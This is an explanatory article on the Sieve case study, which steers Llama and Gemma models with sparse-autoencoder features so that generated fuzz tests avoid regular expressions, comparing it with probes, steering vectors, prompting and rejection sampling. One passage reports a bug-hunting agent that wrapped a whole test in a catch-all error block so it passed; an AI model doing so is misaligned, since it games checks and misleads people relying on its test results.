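# Sieve: steering a code-writing model with sparse-autoencoder features

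## The task: fuzz tests without regular expressions

*Sieve* is a case study in controlling what a language model writes by editing the model's internal state during generation. Adam Karvonen, Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin published it in December 2024 on the blog of Tilde Research, a startup that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Benchify, a young company that sold automated code review, was using a language model to write tests for its customers' programs and wanted those tests to contain no regular expressions. *Sieve* claims that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a model's internal state into recognisable pieces, could suppress the regular expressions with less damage to the rest of the output than the other editing methods tested.

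Tilde Research put the claim more strongly in the code repository's README, as "Pareto dominance". Taken literally, this means that for every setting of a rival method, some setting of an SAE method did at least as well at both removing regular expressions and keeping the output useful.

The result drew attention because researchers had until then used SAEs mostly to examine models. About a year earlier, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had extracted many interpretable features from a very small, one-layer language model. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wrote that Sieve was, if true, "the first known application of SAEs to a found-in-the-wild problem". *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) counted Sieve among the early signs that people were using this kind of editing in real applications.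 It classed Sieve as a contrastive method, which is slightly odd, since Sieve reported beating a contrastive method that it used as a baseline.

The problem was "found in the wild" in the sense that Benchify had it before any interpretability researcher came along, but Karvonen was already doing research on SAEs when he or she came across it. Marks credits Karvonen with spotting the problem and anticipating that interpretability could solve it. Karvonen worked as an independent consultant from September 2024 to January 2025, and describes the job in a CV as using SAE steering against unwanted code generation "for a YC startup" (YC is Y Combinator, the startup incubator that funded Benchify).

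### What Benchify's tests had to do

Max von Hippel, who was finishing a doctorate in formal methods (the mathematical verification of software and hardware), founded Benchify with Juan Castaño, a college friend. Milton Posner reported in *This tool finds errors in code and suggests how to fix them*, a profile for Northeastern University, that the pair raised more than half a million dollars in 2024 and that their first product handled only isolated Python functions. Von Hippel told Posner that engineers hated writing unit tests and that the ways they tested their code did not reliably find problems.

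The product did the testing for them. In its launch text, Benchify described a tool that first wrote a "logical blueprint" of how a piece of code ought to behave and then ran the code on thousands of generated inputs. When an output broke the blueprint, the customer received a minimal input that triggered the failure, along with a unit test that reproduced it. (The company has since changed its line of business: Y Combinator's *Benchify* page now advertises instant repair of code that language models have written.)

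Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, means running a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. Engineers at Meta (2025) list memory corruption and integer overflow among the faults it exposes. A tester can often find such faults just by watching for crashes. Benchify's tests also had to catch functions that return wrong answers without crashing, so each test needed a check that distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones. Every customer's function needed its own check, and Benchify used a language model to write them.

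Many such checks concern text, and this is where regular expressions come in. A regular expression, or regex, is a compact pattern for matching strings of characters. Suppose a function `format_price` turns a number of cents into a price such as `$12.50`. A fuzz test for it might look like this, with the check written in two ways:

```python
import random, re

def check_with_regex(s):
    return re.fullmatch(r"\$\d+\.\d{2}", s) is not None

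def check_with_string_methods(s):
    return s.startswith("$") and len(s.partition(".")[2]) == 2

for _ in range(10_000):
    price = format_price(random.randint(0, 10_000_000))
    assert check_with_regex(price)   # or check_with_string_methods(price)
```

The regex describes the whole string as a dollar sign, one or more digits, a point, and exactly two more digits. The version with string methods, Python's built-in operations on text, checks only for a dollar sign at the start and two characters after the point.

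Suppose `format_price` puts a comma in large amounts, as in `$1,234.50`. The function is correct, but the regex test fails it. This is a false positive, a reported bug that does not exist. The looser check accepts the comma, but it would also accept `$abc.5x`, a real bug that the regex would have caught.

Sieve reports that Benchify observed the model was much more likely to write a test with no false positives when it used string methods, even if the test covered less. Benchify preferred these weaker but more reliable tests, which makes sense for a business that sells bug reports, because an engineer who has chased two or three bugs that didn't exist will probably stop reading the reports. Researchers at Anthropic also prioritized reducing false alarms when they built a bug-hunting agent around property-based testing, a close relative of fuzzing in which a test checks a general property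 on many generated inputs. They reasoned that good tools for developers keep incorrect reports to a minimum.

The Anthropic researchers also ran into the opposite failure. In one run, their agent wrote a test that passed, then found on review that it had wrapped the entire test in a block that caught every error. When the agent removed the block, the test failed and exposed a bug. A test that cannot fail never raises a false alarm, so a low false-positive rate is useful only if the tests can still detect bugs.

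Benchify's observation also warrants some caution because it is a correlation. A model may produce regexes mostly for functions that handle intricate text, and any test of such a function is hard to get right. Banning regexes helps only if the same model then writes a sound test for the same function without them. That seems likely enough in cases like the price example, but less likely where the text format is really complicated.

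### What the company had already tried

Benchify had already tried the obvious remedy of telling the model not to use regexes. According to Marks, the company tried better prompt engineering and also asked a second model to rewrite the first one's answers, but discarded both approaches before Sieve turned to the model's internals.

Benchify's prompt was so long and complicated that the model had difficulty following all of its instructions at once. Changing the prompt to get rid of the regexes made the model misbehave in other ways, and fixing the new fault could cause another. Marks called this a "whack-a-mole" problem. An instruction in a prompt is present throughout generation and competes with every other instruction there. Emphasizing one can change how the model treats the rest, and nobody can predict which one the model will stop following.

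Marks found this believable after running into similar problems with system prompts that held many instructions, but still wanted someone independent to confirm that no simple change to the prompt would work. Marks was surprised that an edit to the model's internals could be more precise than a sentence of English, because natural language can state exactly what a customer wants, while editing a model's state with SAE features often has unintended side effects.

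Still, an internal edit might avoid the whack-a-mole problem because it doesn't change the wording or relative emphasis of the other instructions in the prompt. An engineer can also apply the edit only where the model seems about to write a regex, which a prompt instruction can't do. This depends on finding something inside the model that corresponds to regexes and little else.

### The residual stream, features and steering

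A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the case study, it has 4,096 numbers per token. Later layers read the total left by earlier ones, so changing the vector halfway through the stack can affect everything the model computes afterwards, including its choice of the next token.

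People can seldom interpret one of those 4,096 numbers on its own. Many researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of these vectors. For example, one direction might represent "this code uses a regex" and another "this text is in French", and the vector at any moment would be a mixture of several directions. Sieve requires the hypothesis to hold well enough for regexes, but not for every concept.

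An SAE is a way of finding such directions without telling the network what to look for. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Write $h$ for the residual stream vector at one token and one layer. The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. For the SAEs that the company trained on Llama, the model card of Tilde Research's *sieve_coding* lists the ingredients, which combine as follows:

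$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights and $b_{\text{enc}}$ a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero (the card gives 64 and 512 for $k$). The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few activations that remain. In the notation of Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, the reconstruction is

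$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{f} z_f\, d_f$$

so that, with $\varepsilon$ standing for the error,

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{f} z_f\, d_f + \varepsilon .$$

Each $f$ is a feature, one entry in the SAE's dictionary. Its activation $z_f$ measures how strongly the feature is present at this token, and its decoder direction $d_f$ is the vector that the feature adds to the sum, scaled by $z_f$. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant that the decoder adds. The error $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$ is whatever the dictionary failed to capture, and it is rarely zero. An edit that replaces $h$ with its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ discards the error, along with any information in it that the model was using, whereas an edit that adds a vector to $h$ leaves the error in place.

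Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error while keeping only a few features active at a time. Tilde Research trained its Llama SAEs on one billion tokens from Python questions on Stack Overflow and a set of Python programming instructions, and recommends against using them for general text. For Google's smaller Gemma model, Sieve uses SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. The SAE in the README's example has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 71 are active on an average token.

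The features have no names at first, so a researcher looks at the passages on which a feature is active and decides what they have in common. If a feature is active on `re.compile`, `re.match` and the patterns passed to them, and on hardly anything else, it is reasonable to call it a regex feature. Marks thought the attractive part of the case study was that training had produced a usable feature without anyone having to assemble a labelled collection of regexes.

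Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it generates. The simplest method adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f$, where a negative $\alpha$ reduces the concept's influence. Engineers might want steering because it needs no retraining and they can switch it on or off for each task.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses the same operation as an experiment. It adds one feature at a time to a model's residual stream, samples 64 short continuations for each, and counts how many are computer code.

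The size of $\alpha$ has to be chosen carefully. Hao and colleagues steered two Llama 3 models with contrastive vectors, which are computed from the difference between a model's states on desired and undesired examples. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the intended behaviour became more common at strengths between 0 and 2 and less common beyond that, as the output began to degrade. The 70-billion-parameter model could be steered at strengths up to about 6 before this happened. These vectors are not SAE features, and the numbers do not carry over to other vectors, but the pattern explains why a count of removed regexes alone would be a poor measure of a steering method, since strong enough steering removes the regexes along with the rest of the program.

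A feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well. Tan and colleagues had ten AI agents search an SAE dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best matched a given concept, then compared their choices with those of experts. On telling texts about the concept apart from similar-looking ones, the best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 and the experts scored 98.92. On steering the model towards the concept, the agents' best score was 31.47 and the experts' was 57.75. A feature that is active on every regex in a sample of code may therefore still be poor at keeping regexes out of the next test.

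## How the steering was built

To look for a regex feature, Tilde Research needed an SAE for each model. It used an existing one for Google's Gemma and trained its own for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Ready-made and purpose-built dictionaries

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope because few researchers outside industry can afford to train a full set of SAEs. It covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Most of its SAEs were trained on base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. The usage example in Tilde Research's README attaches such an SAE to an instruction-tuned Gemma, which works only if instruction tuning left the relevant directions roughly unchanged.

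(The example only shows how to call the code and is not the configuration behind the reported results. It also seems to contain a slip. It names `google/gemma-2b-it`, a first-generation Gemma with 2,048 numbers per token in its residual stream, whereas the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 2,304. An SAE built for one cannot read the other's vectors.)

The two sets of SAEs use different rules for when a feature counts as active. Write $u_f = w_f \cdot h + b_f$ for a feature's raw score, where $w_f$ is the feature's row of the encoder matrix and $b_f$ its offset. Gemma Scope uses a rule named JumpReLU, as *SAIF* (2025), a study of how models follow instructions, points out. Each feature has its own threshold $\theta_f$, learned in training:

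$$z_f = \begin{cases} u_f & \text{if } u_f > \theta_f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The TopK rule of the Llama SAEs has no fixed threshold. It keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features at each token, so whether a feature is active depends on how the others score. With $k$ at 64, a regex feature with a score of 2 might be active at one token and inactive at another where 64 other features score higher. With $k$ at 512, many weaker features are also active. The rule is sensible for reconstructing a vector but awkward for a switch that should turn on only for regexes.

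Tilde Research trained the Llama SAEs on the residual stream at layers 8, 10 and 12 of the model's 32. Training took about nine hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). That is a small amount of computing, since Tilde Research estimates that evaluating a single steering method takes about eight hours on one GPU.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma Scope features to suppress a model's knowledge of bioweapons, and it lists the slow and expensive work of training SAEs and labelling their features as a limit on such methods. Training an SAE in nine GPU hours largely removes the training expense for a company with one narrow problem, though someone still has to find the right feature.

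A specialised dictionary may even work better for a narrow task. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which compares specialised SAEs with Gemma Scope, cites an SAE with 34 million features that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, so general dictionaries evidently miss a good deal. *Domain-specific SAEs* tested several training methods on one layer of Gemma 2B. An SAE trained directly on the narrow text, or a general SAE fine-tuned on it, best preserved the model's performance on that text. Another specialised design found rarer features, which human raters in a blind test also judged to be of higher quality. The best training method therefore depends on whether the user wants faithful reconstruction or rare features. Regexes are common in code, so a general dictionary could well be enough for them.

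### Choosing a regex feature

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists a regex feature in one of the general Gemma Scope dictionaries, at layer 19 of the 2-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini labelled it "regular expressions and code snippets related to parsing or manipulating text". The next tokens that its decoder direction promotes most include "pattern", "regex" and "match". Nothing indicates that Sieve used this feature (the README's example loads an SAE for layer 8), but it illustrates a risk of suppressing regex features. String methods also parse and manipulate text, so a feature with this label could be active on `startswith` and `partition` as well as on `re.match`. Suppressing such a feature would discourage the code that Benchify wanted.

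The feature probably responds to something broader than regexes. The catalogue lists it as active on 0.53% of tokens in a sample of general text, or about one in 190, and regexes are surely rarer than that outside code.

One way to avoid the trap is to choose a feature by comparing how often each one is active on two collections of text. Khoriaty and colleagues used one collection about dangerous biology and one about harmless biology. They discarded every feature whose frequency on the harmless text exceeded a small threshold, for example 0.0001, and from the rest kept those most often active on the dangerous text. The equivalent for Benchify would be to compare tests that use regexes with tests of the same functions that use string methods. The choice of second collection matters a lot, because a feature for Python code in general would pass the filter if that collection were ordinary prose.

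Tilde Research also checked how well features detect regexes, separately from how well they steer. Its repository includes a script that compares SAE encoder vectors, steering vectors and linear probes as classifiers. An SAE feature's raw score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so the engineer only has to choose a cut-off to use it as a classifier. A linear probe has the same form, but its weights are learned from labelled examples, while the SAE has already learned its weights without labels.

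Picking the feature still requires labels, but it takes much less information than fitting a probe. In principle, 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to choose one of the dictionary's 16,384 features, whereas a probe on Gemma 2 has to fit 2,304 weights. This could give the SAE an advantage when there are few good examples, provided that the dictionary contains a good regex feature.

The SAE might divide a single concept, such as regular expressions, among several features, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* describes as feature splitting. One feature might be active on `re.compile` and another on the pattern inside the quotation marks, so suppressing the first would leave the second untouched. Tilde Research's code allows for more than one feature, but a user who wants different ones has to edit the feature numbers and the layer by hand in a file of helper functions.

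### Constant and conditional edits

The code offers three SAE edits: `CONSTANT_SAE`, `CONDITIONAL_PER_TOKEN` and `CONDITIONAL_PER_INPUT`. In the README, Tilde Research describes the first as direct manipulation of a feature and the conditional kind as dependent on activation, but gives no formulas. The formulas below are the simplest that fit these descriptions. In them, $h_t$ is the residual stream vector at token $t$, $\alpha$ is a positive strength and $\theta$ is a cut-off. A square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

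$$\text{constant:}\quad h_t \leftarrow h_t - \alpha\, d_f$$

$$\text{per token:}\quad h_t \leftarrow h_t - \alpha\,[\,z_{t,f} > \theta\,]\, d_f$$

$$\text{per input:}\quad h_t \leftarrow h_t - \alpha\,[\,\max_{s \le t} z_{s,f} > \theta\,]\, d_f$$

The constant edit pushes against the regex direction at every token, while the per-token edit does so only at tokens where the feature is active. On this reading, the per-input edit starts at the first token where the feature is active, in the prompt or the text so far, and continues to the end.

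In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, which develops a similar idea, Lee, Padhi and colleagues argue that existing steering methods change a model's behaviour indiscriminately. This makes them no use for content moderation or for specialised assistants that should refuse some requests and answer others. Their method applies steering only to some inputs, which it identifies from the model's activations as it runs.

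Benchify's prompt told the model not to use regexes, and a regex feature may well be active on that instruction. A per-input condition would then be met before the model had written anything, so the edit would effectively always be on. An engineer could avoid this by checking only the tokens that the model generates.

The formulas above also assume a fixed step of size $\alpha$. A description of the code in the discussion under Marks's post is looser: the code shifts the activations along the decoder directions by "a corresponding amount". Another participant calls one of the edits clamping, which means setting a feature to a chosen value $v$ whatever its activation was before:

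$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + [\,z_{t,f} > \theta\,]\,(v - z_{t,f})\, d_f$$

Setting $v = 0$ removes the feature's contribution. A negative $v$ pushes the feature to a value below zero, which SAE activations cannot take on their own.

### The forward hook

All of these edits need a way into the model while it runs. A forward hook is a function that a programmer attaches to one layer. Each time the layer finishes, the hook receives its output and can change it before the next layer reads it. The following per-token hook is an illustration and not Tilde Research's own code:

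```python
def hook(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0]                        # batch x tokens x width
    z = torch.relu(h @ w_enc + b_enc)    # one feature, at every token
    active = (z > threshold).unsqueeze(-1)
    h = h - alpha * active * d_dec
    return (h,) + output[1:]
```

Removing `active` from the fifth line makes the steering constant. The per-input edit takes slightly more work. Generation software usually stores its results for earlier tokens and passes only the newest token through the layers, so the hook has to record whether the feature has already been active.

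The hook computes only the chosen feature. *SAIF* describes running the whole SAE, adding the scaled decoder direction to its output, and returning the sum to the residual stream. Unlike the hook, this procedure loses the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ at every token, even where there is no regex.

Computing one feature also takes less computation than running the full SAE. On Gemma 2, encoding a token with all 16,384 features takes about 38 million multiplications, while one feature takes 2,304. This saving is small relative to the model itself, which has about 2.6 billion parameters and performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so leaving $\varepsilon$ in place is probably the greater benefit. A participant in the discussion under Marks's post also said that running the full SAE might have been fine with models this small.

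The shortcut of computing only one feature is inexact for Llama, whose SAE uses TopK. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, so a hook can reproduce that feature's activation exactly. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest features, and a hook can't determine whether a feature is among them without computing the others. A hook that computes one feature therefore needs its own cut-off, which will not exactly match the SAE's rule for when the feature is active.

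A useful feature also has to be active slightly before the regex. Suppose the model has just written `return` in a checking function. Its vector at that token has to carry information about what comes next. If the regex feature is already active there, the edit lowers the chance of `re`, and the model may write `s.startswith` instead. If the feature becomes active only after the model has written `re`, the edit comes too late to prevent it and could leave a half-finished call that does not run. A sample of finished code with labels on the regexes themselves would therefore be a poor test of whether a feature is active early enough.

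### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A fuzz test has 400 tokens, and the feature is active on six of them, the first being token 120. The six activations are 4, 10, 12, 9, 3 and 2, the decoder direction has length 1, and $\alpha$ is 8. A second 400-token test contains no regex, but the feature is mistakenly active on token 120, with a value of 2. The total shift is the sum of the lengths of all the edits.

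| Edit | Regex test: tokens edited | Regex test: total shift | Regex-free test: tokens edited | Regex-free test: total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 400 | 3,200 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Per input | 281 | 2,248 | 281 | 2,248 |
| Per token | 6 | 48 | 1 | 8 |
| Clamp to 0 | 6 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Clamp to −8 | 6 | 88 | 1 | 10 |

The total is a crude measure, since an edit at the token before `re` matters more than one at a closing bracket. A per-token edit may also need a larger $\alpha$ than a constant one, because it applies at only six tokens. Still, nearly all of the edits in constant steering fall on tokens that have nothing to do with regexes, and each of those edits could damage something else.

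Without the mistake at token 120, the last four rows would show no edits for the regex-free test. When the feature is inactive, the bracket equals zero and the model runs exactly as it would without the hook. A conditional edit can therefore harm a regex-free test only through false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the variant. Suppose the feature is wrongly active on one token in a thousand, independently at each token. The per-token edit then changes an average of 0.4 tokens per regex-free test. The per-input edit steers a third of these tests from the false alarm onwards and leaves the rest unchanged. A detector with a low error rate per token can therefore still be too unreliable for a per-input switch.

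Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but may miss some regexes. Khoriaty and colleagues raised theirs after finding that features were rarely exactly zero, so an edit triggered by any value above zero happened too often. That finding is odd, because nearly all of an SAE's features should be zero at any given token. Perhaps they measured the scores before applying the JumpReLU threshold.

Their results also show that a conditional edit can still lower accuracy on unrelated questions. With the raised cut-off, accuracy on questions about dangerous biology fell from 58.6% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a mixture of history, geography, ageing and computer science questions also fell, from 57.1% to 55.2%. If the edit left the rest of each vector alone, this smaller drop must have come from features that were active where they should not have been.

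In the forum discussion of Sieve, one participant found it unsurprising that conditional steering did less damage than a prompt, because a prompt is present on every input, but added that much depended on the encoder's quality as a classifier. Another asked whether clamping a feature to zero isn't always conditional in this sense. It is, because with $v = 0$ the edit is $-z_{t,f}\,d_f$, which is zero whenever the feature is inactive. Stronger edits need an explicit condition. Without one, clamping to −8 would push a feature from 0 to −8 wherever it is inactive, which is constant steering again at nearly every token.

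Participants also compared this with orthogonalisation, which removes the part of $h_t$ along the feature's direction. The size of that edit also depends on $h_t$, and one participant expected it to do little damage unless the direction was present. But the dictionary's 16,384 directions must overlap in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so $h_t$ will usually have a small component along the regex direction even when the text is about something else, and orthogonalisation removes that too.

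None of these conditions determines what the model writes in place of a regex. When Khoriaty and colleagues tried to break their most strongly steered model with an adversarial attack, it kept producing gibberish. Gibberish is acceptable when the goal is to withhold dangerous knowledge, but Benchify needed working Python at the tokens where the edit applied.

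## How it was compared with the alternatives

Tilde Research had steered models write fuzz tests under each method, at a range of strengths, to test whether they still wrote usable Python. The comparison covered one of Google's small Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tilde Research released its SAEs for Llama so that others can repeat that half of the comparison.

### What the evaluation measured

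According to the README, each method needs eight GPU hours for 200 generations. Probe methods take longer, because the user must first generate data and train the probes. Eight hours works out to almost two and a half minutes per generation, which is slow for a few hundred tokens from a model this small. There are therefore probably 200 generations at each strength, with the eight hours covering all the strengths.

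Small differences between methods mean little with samples of this size. If 20 of 200 tests contain a regex, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 15%. Even a setting that produces no regexes in 200 tests could have a true rate of 1.5%.

A program can count regexes by searching the text for them, but quality is harder to measure. The repository includes a script that uses a language model to evaluate the steered model's output. A model that reads a test can notice broken syntax or a missing check, but Benchify's complaint was about false positives, and the surest way to find those is to run the test on a function known to be correct. Running it on copies of the function with deliberate bugs would show whether it can still catch bugs. The README mentions neither kind of run.

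Tilde Research also ran the methods on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, to see whether steering damaged the models' general ability. A conditional edit will almost certainly pass this check because questions about history or law seldom activate a regex feature, whereas a constant edit applies to every question. MMLU is a reasonable check for a company that uses one steered model for many purposes, but Benchify could have switched the steering off for everything except fuzz tests.

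MMLU may also miss damage to long outputs, because the model answers each question with a single token. *CorrSteer* (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B with SAE features, and one version of the method changed 879 MMLU answers, 182 of them for the worse. The share of harmful changes tended to be higher on tasks with longer answers, where the effects of steering build up from token to token. In *YaPO* (2026), a study of steering towards particular cultures, several methods all scored close to the unsteered model on MMLU, so the test hardly separated them. MMLU does detect some failures, since *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that feature steering pushed MMLU accuracy far below what simple prompting gave. But a steady score is weak evidence that a 400-token program is still sound.

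### Baselines built from labelled examples

The steering-vector baseline used contrastive activation addition, for which Hao and colleagues give the formula. A researcher collects a set $D$ of paired texts, with $x^+$ showing the desired behaviour and $x^-$ the undesired one. The model reads both, and the researcher records its residual stream vector $h$ at the last token of each. The steering vector is the average difference:

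$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x^+,\,x^-)\in D}\big(h(x^+) - h(x^-)\big), \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v .$$

For Benchify's problem, $x^+$ might be a fuzz test that has just begun a check with string methods, and $x^-$ a test of the same function that has just begun a regex. Any other consistent difference between the two sides also ends up in $v$. If the regex examples test harder functions, for instance, adding $v$ also pushes the model towards code for easier functions.

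Hao and colleagues steered Llama 3 70B at strength 2 and found that a steering vector made from one pair cut its MMLU score by 60% on average, while a vector made from 55 pairs cut it by 7.4%. The benefit of more examples levelled off at around 80 to 100. They also found that the vectors worked reliably only on text like the examples they came from. A fair baseline for Sieve would therefore need about a hundred pairs, taken from prompts as long and complicated as Benchify's.

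The other baseline, a linear probe, estimates the probability that a vector $h$ belongs to the regex class as

$$P(\text{regex}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training fits $w$ and $b$ to the labels. To steer with the probe, an engineer subtracts a multiple of its direction, $h_t \leftarrow h_t - \alpha\, w/\lVert w\rVert$.

A probe can be an excellent detector and still steer badly, because training rewards $w$ only for telling the examples apart. The textbook case makes this clear. If the two classes form bell-shaped clouds with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how much the numbers in $h$ vary and how they vary together), then the best classifier has

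$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The steering vector, by contrast, lies along the plain difference in means. The extra factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little. That helps classification because those directions have less noise, but steering along them can move the model into states it never reaches on its own.

An SAE avoids forcing one vector to do both jobs, because training can make a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction quite different.

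### The result

Tilde Research reported that the SAE methods Pareto-dominated the alternatives. It based this claim on frontiers it plotted for the models, which show the best trade-offs each method reached, at any strength, between removing regexes and preserving the output. Karvonen's CV describes the SAE methods as "convincingly beating baseline methods". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of SAEs as probing tools, listed this kind of use among applications where SAEs "seem to be state of the art".

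According to Marks, the SAE edits won because good data that isolate regex use are hard to collect, which handicaps any method trained on labels, and because the edits had fewer side effects than the baselines.

Some of the advantage could come from how the comparison groups the methods. The sample configuration in the README contains all three SAE edits but only one steering-vector edit, which is constant. A frontier that takes the best points from three methods has more chances to benefit from a lucky sample of 200 than a frontier from one method.

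The grouping also mixes up the direction of an edit with its timing. A constant SAE edit and a constant steering vector differ only in direction, so comparing them would show whether the SAE's direction is better. A per-token SAE edit also differs in timing. To find out how much the timing matters, an engineer could use the regex feature as the trigger and the contrastive vector as the edit. If that combination did as well as the full SAE method, the SAE would be useful for detecting when to edit, but its decoder direction would add little.

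Timing may matter a lot. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared steering only the last token of the prompt with steering every token. With the baselines at their best settings, steering every token made MMLU performance collapse and produced fragments of web addresses instead of answers. Steering every token with the paper's own method preserved most of the model's ability, so direction matters too.

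### Prompting

The evidence that prompting failed comes mostly from Benchify, which had tried to fix its prompt before the study began. Benchify wanted this simpler solution to work, so its account is useful, but it is not a measurement. The study's own runs started from a prompt that already told the model not to use regexes, so the results without steering show how well that one instruction worked.

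Dhruv Pai said the team also repeated the instruction several times in the system prompt, right before generation, and saw no improvement. He called this "very circumstantial evidence", which seems right, because repetition makes an instruction more prominent but adds no information. A prompt engineer would more likely tell the model what to do instead ("check the output with `startswith`, `partition` and `isdigit`"), include two or three finished tests as examples, or split the long prompt into separate calls. Benchify may have already tried some of these without success, but they would still be worth running through the same evaluation so that prompting could be plotted alongside the steering methods.

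*AxBench* (2025), a large benchmark on two Gemma 2 models, found that prompting outperformed every steering method tested. However, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark was not entirely fair to SAEs.

### The probe's training data

Marks estimated a 30% chance that the team "just got unlucky" with its probe data, and wanted independent confirmation that a better dataset was hard to build. Marks had long argued that interpretability would be most useful where something structural prevents people from collecting good labels, and regexes did not look like such a case. Marks found the data problem "tricky and annoying" but guessed, with low confidence, that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train probes that beat the SAEs.

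The labels are easy to produce, because a short program can find every regex in a generated test and mark the tokens just before it. Confounding is a harder problem, since a probe could learn to recognise functions that handle intricate text rather than signs that the model is about to write a regex. Sampling many tests for each function would remove much of this confounding. If a tenth of the samples contain a regex, 1,000 samples give about 100 positive examples, each with a counterpart for the same function that contains no regex. Hao and colleagues found that the benefit of more data levelled off at roughly that number for steering vectors, though a probe with thousands of weights may need more.

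Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that most comparisons of SAEs with probes use well-defined tasks, good labels and data much like the training data, and so may underestimate SAEs in messier practical settings. Regex detection has clean labels, which should favour the probe. But a probe trained on short, tidy code samples would be applied to quite different data when the model is halfway through writing a test under Benchify's long prompt. If the team trained its probes on such samples, the SAE may have done better because its dictionary was learned from far more varied text. Training the probe on the model's own outputs under the real prompt would settle the question with fairly little effort.

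Marks would still credit the SAE with saving its users the work of labelling, even if a better probe outperformed it. That is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a convenience, but it doesn't support the claim of Pareto dominance, which is about performance rather than effort.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest alternative is rejection sampling, which does not change the model. A program checks each finished test for a regex, discards the test if it finds one, and asks the model for another. A participant in the forum discussion of Sieve raised this, and Karvonen replied that the team had not considered it, but that it was a strong baseline and would probably do well here.

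This is a serious gap because regexes are easy to find. Any search reliable enough to score the experiment could also reject the bad outputs. Karvonen said the team was looking for problems at other companies where string matching cannot determine success, since steering is more likely to be practical there. Enforcing a rule against a condescending tone would be one such problem.

The cost of rejection sampling depends on how often the model fails. If each attempt breaks a rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts per acceptable output is $1/(1-p)$. With $n$ independent rules that all have to hold at once, it is

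$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^n}.$$

Another participant used this arithmetic to defend steering. For one rule, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% reduces the expected number of attempts from 1.11 to 1.01, which is hardly worth the effort. For twenty rules, the same cut in each rule's failure rate reduces the expected number from 8.2 to 1.2. The table gives other cases.

| Failure rate per rule | 1 rule | 5 rules | 20 rules |
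|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 5.9 | about 1,250 |

The column for one rule applies to Benchify because, as someone else in the discussion noted, its prompt worked well enough for every constraint except the one on regexes. Using SAEs to enforce twenty rules would also require intervening much more heavily in the model, with more side effects, so the low figure for twenty steered rules is probably optimistic.

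However, the average number of attempts per test can be much higher than the average failure rate implies. Suppose the model never writes a regex for nine functions in ten, but writes one 99% of the time for the tenth. The average failure rate is 9.9%, which implies about 1.11 attempts per test. The true average is 10.9, because the tenth function needs 100 attempts. Functions that handle intricate text formats could well behave like this. One remedy would be to start without steering and turn it on for a function only after two or three failed attempts. The regex search would then determine when to steer, and most tests would come from an unmodified model.

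### Early commitment

The original suggestion was to reject single lines. Karvonen agreed with another participant that whole blocks would need resampling, because the code before a line with a regex is often already written for a regex. That code may lack an import or variables that another solution needs.

By the same reasoning, a conditional edit may come too late even when the feature is active before the regex itself. Suppose a model has written `import re` at the top of a test, then a comment introducing a pattern check, then `pattern =`. If the regex feature becomes active only now, the edit discourages a regex where the code needs one. The model may write an ordinary string instead and pass it to `re.match` a few lines later. The edit also doesn't erase the plan. At each new token, the model uses its stored results for earlier tokens, including the import and the comment, and can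 recover the plan from them.

If the feature is already active at the word `import`, the edit can prevent the model from committing to regular expressions. The edit must also keep working after that point. If the model omits `import re` but later calls `re.match`, the test crashes on its first input, and Benchify's customer could receive that crash as another false positive.

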